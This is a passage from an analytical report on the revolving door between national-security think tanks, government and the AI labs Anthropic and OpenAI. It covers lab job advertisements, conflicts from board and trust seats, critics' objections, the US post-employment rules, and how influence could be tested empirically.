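Job advertisements describe the work better than biographies do, and they suggest who could get these jobs without working in government first. Four recent advertisements cover most of the range of roles.

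Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* (2026) describes a job on the company's national security team. The lead drafts policy proposals and argues for them outside Anthropic, helps set the company's rules for reducing security risks from its products, and supports work with government partners on testing and deploying models.

Anthropic's *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* role is closer to think-tank research. The analyst follows AI development abroad, including computing power, energy, company finances and government policy, and briefs officials and congressional staff. In the advertisement, Anthropic asks for research skills in Mandarin and lists policy experience in government, think tanks or the private sector as an advantage. Someone who has spent several years reading Chinese technical documents at CSET would need to learn how a company works, but little else.

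OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) describes an adviser who works between the policy staff and the technical safety teams, and helps the company decide what to tell governments about risks such as cyberattacks and AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* describes the other post, which manages relations with the government agencies that test models for cyber capabilities. Technical staff will often design and run the tests, while the lead negotiates terms such as access, timing and how to share the findings.

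| Post | Lab | Advertised pay | Experience | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security policy lead | Anthropic | $295,000 to $345,000 | 10 years or more | Top-secret, current or held within two years |
| Geopolitics analyst | Anthropic | $265,000 to $295,000 | 7 years or more | Not mentioned |
| Senior technical adviser | OpenAI | $136,800 to $325,000, plus equity | 5 years or more | Not mentioned |
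| Cyber evaluation lead | OpenAI | $252,000 to $342,000, plus equity | No number of years given | Top-secret |

Security clearances probably explain much of why so many of the known moves are indirect. Recent officials often have one, but think-tank researchers who have never worked for the government usually don't. Some at RAND do because of its government contracts. Clearances are also slow to get, and an employer can't simply pay for one.

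The other two advertisements suggest the opposite. OpenAI's core requirements for its technical adviser include being trusted within the AI safety and governance communities, while national security experience is only "a significant plus". Plenty of people at IAPS or RAND fit that description. So at least some of these jobs are open to someone coming directly from a think tank, and it would be a little surprising if nobody had made that move.

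Building ties with think tanks is part of the work. OpenAI's technical adviser is to "build and sustain trusted relationships" with think tanks, safety researchers, standards bodies and current or former officials. Anthropic wants its geopolitics analyst to get to know outside analysts and researchers. Companies in most industries do this, and a lab that ignored outside experts would be worse. But it makes a former CSET or RAND employee's contacts useful to a lab, along with their knowledge, and some of those contacts are former colleagues who write about the lab.

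### Anthropic staff with think-tank seats

Joel Meyer, who leads Anthropic's public-sector work with civilian federal agencies, also sits on CSET's advisory board. According to CSET's page *Joel Meyer*, he was previously a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force, and a director at the NSC. CSET announced the board's founding members in October 2025, but it is unclear whether Meyer was already at Anthropic then.

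An advisory board usually has no control over what researchers publish, and nothing suggests that this one does. But Meyer's seat is more sensitive than an Anthropic scientist's would be, because his side of the company deals with government customers and CSET advises the government on AI. CSET discloses his employer in the first line of his biography, and the known tie between CSET and the company is Meyer himself rather than funding.

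Michael Sellitto has held a position at CNAS since before 2025. CNAS lists him as an adjunct senior fellow and as Anthropic's head of global affairs, while the Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto* gives his title as head of international policy. He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CNAS's page on him, which shows his Anthropic title at the top, includes the article "Pacing AI without Washington" among his recent publications and news.

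With Fontaine on Anthropic's trust, CNAS has ties to the company in both directions.

### More hires came from government

All three people in the table who moved did so indirectly, and two of them, Chhabra and Buchanan, came through the White House. About four years passed between their work at CSET and their work for Anthropic, though Buchanan's gap is harder to pin down because he was formally on leave from Georgetown while in government. Their White House jobs were longer, more senior and far more recent than their CSET jobs, so it is hard to believe that Anthropic hired them mainly for their think-tank research.

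The labs have hired many more people from government than the few described here. In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The 14 include Chhabra, who is also one of the think-tank cases. Albergotti also found policy staff at Anthropic who had worked for Republicans, and a count of Biden officials would not include them.

Some of the most prominent hires of 2026 came from outside the four think tanks altogether:

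- James Baker ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, an internal office for long-range strategy, from 2015 to 2025. He became a strategist-in-residence at Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026).
- Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, was due to start on 6 July as head of a new OpenAI team on frontier AI policy and long-term governance, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. The Next Web (2026) linked the timing to OpenAI's plans to go public.
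- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had recently stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large foreign policy think tank, when Anthropic announced him as its first chief global affairs officer. He is the trustee who left the Long-Term Benefit Trust in August to take a job at the company.

Cuéllar's move to Anthropic was more direct than any documented from the four think tanks, and his job is more senior than Chhabra's. He oversees Anthropic's policy work and government relations worldwide and reports to its president, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

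Anthropic has also recruited from universities and rival labs. When it launched the Anthropic Institute, it named three founding hires: a Yale Law School fellow who had worked at Google DeepMind, an economics professor on leave, and someone who had studied AI's social effects at OpenAI. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised a larger policy team and its first Washington office, which would give it more reason to hire locally.

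The four think tanks therefore look like a small source of senior staff for the labs. It is difficult to say how small, because the best count available was not designed to find direct moves from think tanks to labs. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) covers people who had held senior jobs under Biden, so it would omit any analysts who left RAND for OpenAI without ever working in government.

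## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over the hires

The think tanks supplied few of the labs' senior staff, but the labs' hiring drew objections from the Trump administration, a progressive watchdog, a socialist magazine and two academics. Most of the objections concerned former government officials or professors, so they apply only partly to people from CSET, CNAS, RAND and IAPS.

### Partisanship

The first complaint came from administration officials working on AI. By mid-2025 they were "aggravated" by Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staff, according to two people who spoke to The Information. In June Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but it then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. The Daily Beast's gossip item *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* joked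 that the Democrats now had their own AI company, and named Chhabra and Buchanan among its examples.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Two days later his AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote on X that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration was over. He was responding to a 2024 clip in which the investor Marc Andreessen recalled Biden officials saying that they wanted AI left to two or three big companies under government control. Sacks implied that the people who planned this had gone to work for one of the companies it would have favoured. His post got nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

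Some Biden AI staff did move quickly to Anthropic. But by August OpenAI had hired more senior Biden officials than Anthropic. Andreessen's account of what officials told him in private also comes from an investor in AI start-ups, which such a policy would have hurt.

Anthropic's best reply is that it has brought in Republicans. The advisory council it set up in August 2025 includes Fontaine and the former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat. CDO Magazine (2025) also lists Patrick Shanahan, acting defense secretary in Trump's first term, as a member. In February 2026 Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, on its board. In September it hired Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, to run its strategy on computing power.

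OpenAI has also hired at least three former Trump officials, according to Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report. One of them, Thomas Lind, worked on AI policy for the national cyber director before joining OpenAI's national security policy team.

Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at CNAS quoted in the same report, said the administration can affect the labs through procurement, export controls and supply-chain designations, and is willing to. If she is right, the labs hire whoever can get a hearing from the people in power. This answers the charge of partisanship fairly well, but it makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that the labs are buying access. The access didn't protect Anthropic much. Liddell was appointed in the same month as Trump's order, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

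### Influence over the next administration

The Revolving Door Project objected from the left. It wants a future Democratic administration to keep people who joined the AI industry out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement. It published a tracker on 3 August 2026 to show how many such people there are.

Its researchers searched for people who had held senior posts in Biden's executive branch and now work for an AI company or sit on the board of one. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. The tracker had 98 names at its launch, and nine days later Revolving Door Project counted more than 100.

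| Company | Former senior Biden officials, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 |
| Anthropic | 14 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Palantir | 3 |

More than half of the people the Revolving Door Project tracked are not at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The project defines "AI company" broadly to include chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI start-ups. It also counts people whose work seems far from lobbying, such as the manager of Meta's child safety project.

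The tracker lists former Biden officials, so it includes Chhabra because of his job at the NSC, not his time at CSET.

A bigger weakness is that the tracker has no comparison group. The researchers looked only for former officials at AI companies, so the tracker can't show whether those companies hire more of them than banks, law firms or arms manufacturers do. There is also no figure for the total pool of officials. A president makes roughly 4,000 political appointments, and 100 people would be 2.5% of that. But the tracker covers only senior staff and isn't limited to political appointees, so the true share could be much higher.

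Pirate Wires looked at what 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy were doing now, along with 10 people from a Defense Department office whom it considered less partisan. Most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and only some to the AI industry. Starting with former staff is a better way to find out where people go, although 35 is a small group and the journalists chose whom to include. The results are also the best evidence against the impression Sacks's post could leave, that the whole team had moved to Anthropic.

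It is less of a reply to the Revolving Door Project. Pirate Wires says many of these people are waiting for another chance to write national policy. They can wait at a university while also working for a lab. Buchanan, for example, is a professor who advises Anthropic. A count that gives each person one employer will miss people like him. His combination of jobs is probably more convenient than a full-time lab post for someone who hopes to return to government.

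The watchdog's main point, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that an official who expects to work for a lab between administrations has a reason to treat the labs leniently while in office. But banning everyone who has worked at a lab would leave the next administration short of people who know how the labs operate, without reducing what the labs know about the government.

### Fontaine's two roles

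On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objected to Richard Fontaine's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fontaine was then one of four trustees and still chief executive of CNAS. He also runs the North American group of the Trilateral Commission, a private club of officials, executives and academics. Jacobin argued that the choice of trustees shows how Anthropic understands the interests of humanity, and that Fontaine's presence is a sign that the company, the effective altruism movement and the security establishment are merging.

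Jacobin's main concern is the security establishment's influence on Anthropic. For anyone who relies on CNAS's research, Anthropic's influence on CNAS is the more serious question, because Fontaine runs CNAS but is only one of several Anthropic trustees.

CNAS and Anthropic had already published material that answers part of this. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, as Anthropic repeated when Fontaine joined, and are paid only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026). Fontaine's CNAS biography, *Richard Fontaine*, mentions the trust in its second sentence. CNAS also keeps editorial control of its publications and lists its donors every year.

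A trustee with no financial stake in the company can still gain from it later, as Cuéllar did when he moved from the trust to a senior job there. He had been a trustee only since January 2026, according to Anthropic. If the trust has a waiting period, it didn't stop him. There is no sign that Fontaine wants such a job, but the rule on financial stakes doesn't prevent him from taking one.

The disclosure is also easy to miss, because readers of CNAS's work won't usually look up its chief executive. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a CNAS report on managing AI risks, names its funder, Founders Pledge, at the front, next to a paragraph on CNAS's independence. The front matter doesn't mention that CNAS's chief executive is a trustee of one of the companies the report would affect.

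The recommendations don't look like a favour to Anthropic. Under them, Congress would protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and the White House would prepare a plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary testing fails. Such rules would bind Anthropic too, though it might mind them less than its rivals would, given how much it advertises its work on safety.

A March 2026 CNAS panel on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a more awkward case. Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, called the government's treatment of the company "totally inappropriate" and an act of "retribution". He had substantial reasons. The government had previously used the supply-chain label against Chinese companies such as Huawei, and the military was using Anthropic's tools in planning operations against Iran within a day of the government applying the label to the company.

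He may well be right, and might well have taken the same view if Fontaine had never joined the trust. But Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup'* (2026), which reported his remarks, doesn't mention that his boss is an Anthropic trustee. Someone on the panel may have mentioned it at the event. Readers of the article would have wanted to know, and a standard disclosure in CNAS's AI publications and event notices would make it harder for reporters to leave out.

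### The loss of independent experts

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Bharat Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that as experts join the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Both hold academic posts, at Stanford and the University of Texas, and have watched friends and colleagues leave universities for the labs.

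The essay's argument starts from the fact that lab staff use models months ahead of anything the public has. It cites an OpenAI figure that the median researcher there has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. People outside the labs have to judge these systems without having worked with them, and the essay argues that this gap grows as more of the people who could judge them join the labs.

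The argument also applies to think tanks, perhaps more strongly, since they mostly advise the government. The CNAS report makes a similar complaint that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. But Egan and colleagues add that the private sector lacks national security expertise. If so, a security analyst who leaves a think tank for a lab brings expertise the lab needs, but the think tank loses it.

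Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest case for joining an AI lab. He is a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model, Claude, should behave. He came from a funder rather than a think tank, and his new job isn't in security. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that AI companies can do some useful things that nobody else can, such as setting good industry practice for testing dangerous models. He also wanted direct contact with work he had been writing about as an outsider.

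Carlsmith takes the objections seriously:

- On the concentration of talent, he agrees that too many safety-minded people may be going to Anthropic, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".
- On free speech, he agreed terms before he started. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there, and he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.
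- On money, he intends to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his shares lose value.

He admits that informal pressure could still affect what he writes, and says that being unable to write what he wants would be a strong reason to quit.

This defence is unusually candid, but it doesn't apply well to the jobs that think-tank security staff get. An analyst hired to argue for a lab's policies can hardly ask to criticise them in public as well. Chhabra still testifies to Congress about chip controls, but he does so as an Anthropic official, and listeners have to discount his testimony accordingly. Still, so few moves from the four think tanks are documented that it would be an exaggeration to say the labs have emptied them.

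### Which rules apply

The main American law on jobs after government is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It is a criminal law, and it mostly restricts whom a former official may contact on behalf of a new employer. The main limits for people leaving the executive branch are these:

| Who | How long | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Any former official | Permanently | Represent someone before the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter they worked on substantially |
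| Any former official | Two years | Do the same for specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year |
| Senior officials | One year | Contact their old agency to seek official action for someone else |
| The most senior officials | Two years | Do the same with their old agency or top officials across the executive branch |

The permanent ban covers only matters that involve particular parties, such as a contract with one company. A general regulation like the chip export controls usually doesn't count, so an official who wrote it can later argue for it at a lab. Former executive officials can lobby Congress, and they can generally advise colleagues behind the scenes. The one-year limit for people who left with Biden expired in January 2026. The law also applies to people on loan from a university, as Buchanan was.

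Other rules cover moves from labs into government, which are the moves that concern the Revolving Door Project. People who make them must generally stay out of matters involving the lab for a year, unless the agency allows it, and out of matters that would affect any shares they still own. These restrictions are much weaker than a ban on hiring them.

None of this applies to think-tank staff who have never worked for the government. A RAND analyst can finish a paper on AI regulation and start at OpenAI days later, unless RAND's rules or the analyst's contract prevent it. Think tanks differ in what they publish about their rules. Brookings, which is not one of the four think tanks covered here, states that its conflict-of-interest policies bind all its scholars, including non-resident ones. A rule like that would cover someone such as Sellitto, whose main job is at Anthropic and who has a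 secondary post at CNAS.

CNAS's published funding guidelines cover donors and staff who advise political campaigns in some detail. Staff may do campaign work only in their own time, without using CNAS resources or implying that they speak for CNAS. The guidelines contain nothing comparable on posts at companies, or on what staff may work on while looking for another job. CNAS may have internal rules on both. RAND had some process in 2023, when it checked Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest, though he gave up the seat within months.

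### A test from the patent office

The critics mostly infer influence from where people work. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's study of US patent examiners, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), is an example of better evidence. It tested whether examiners are more generous to firms that later hire them. Some examiners leave the patent office for law firms that file applications for inventors, so they have spent years ruling on the work of possible employers.

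The patent office suits this kind of study because examiners don't choose their cases. Within a technical field, the office assigns applications more or less without regard to which firm filed them. The study could therefore compare how examiners treated the firm that later hired them with how they treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that same firm.

Examiners approved applications from their future employers at a rate about 8.5 to 12 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the usual approval rate was around two-thirds.

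There is some evidence against the explanation that examiners joined the firms they favoured simply because they shared a view of what deserves a patent. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms they might plausibly have wanted to join, especially in years when firms were hiring. Later patents also cited the favoured patents less often, which suggests that they were weaker.

These numbers don't apply to think tanks, because an examiner makes hundreds of yes-or-no decisions about named firms, while a think-tank researcher writes a few papers a year on topics they choose. A researcher who believes in export controls may argue for them and then join Anthropic because it supports them too, without either side doing the other a favour.

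A similar test for AI policy would need, at least:

- complete staff lists for each think tank by year, with where each person went next and when they began talking to the new employer
- each person's policy recommendations, scored for which labs they would help by readers who don't know where the author ended up
- a comparison group of colleagues who worked on the same topics and then stayed, or left for other kinds of employer.

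It would work best on questions where the labs disagree, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over licensing in 2023, because a paper that helps every lab equally gives no evidence of which one its author hoped to join.

Even with all this, there may be too few cases. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, about the size found at the patent office, would take roughly 300 scored recommendations from people who later joined labs and as many from people who didn't. Three documented movers could not have made that many, and recommendations by the same person aren't independent.

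Government decisions would be easier to study, because officials award many contracts and rule on many export licences, and each decision involves a named company. Studying them would test the former officials rather than the think-tank researchers, but most of the documented movers were both. The obstacle is that the public can see who won a contract but usually not which officials took part in the decision.
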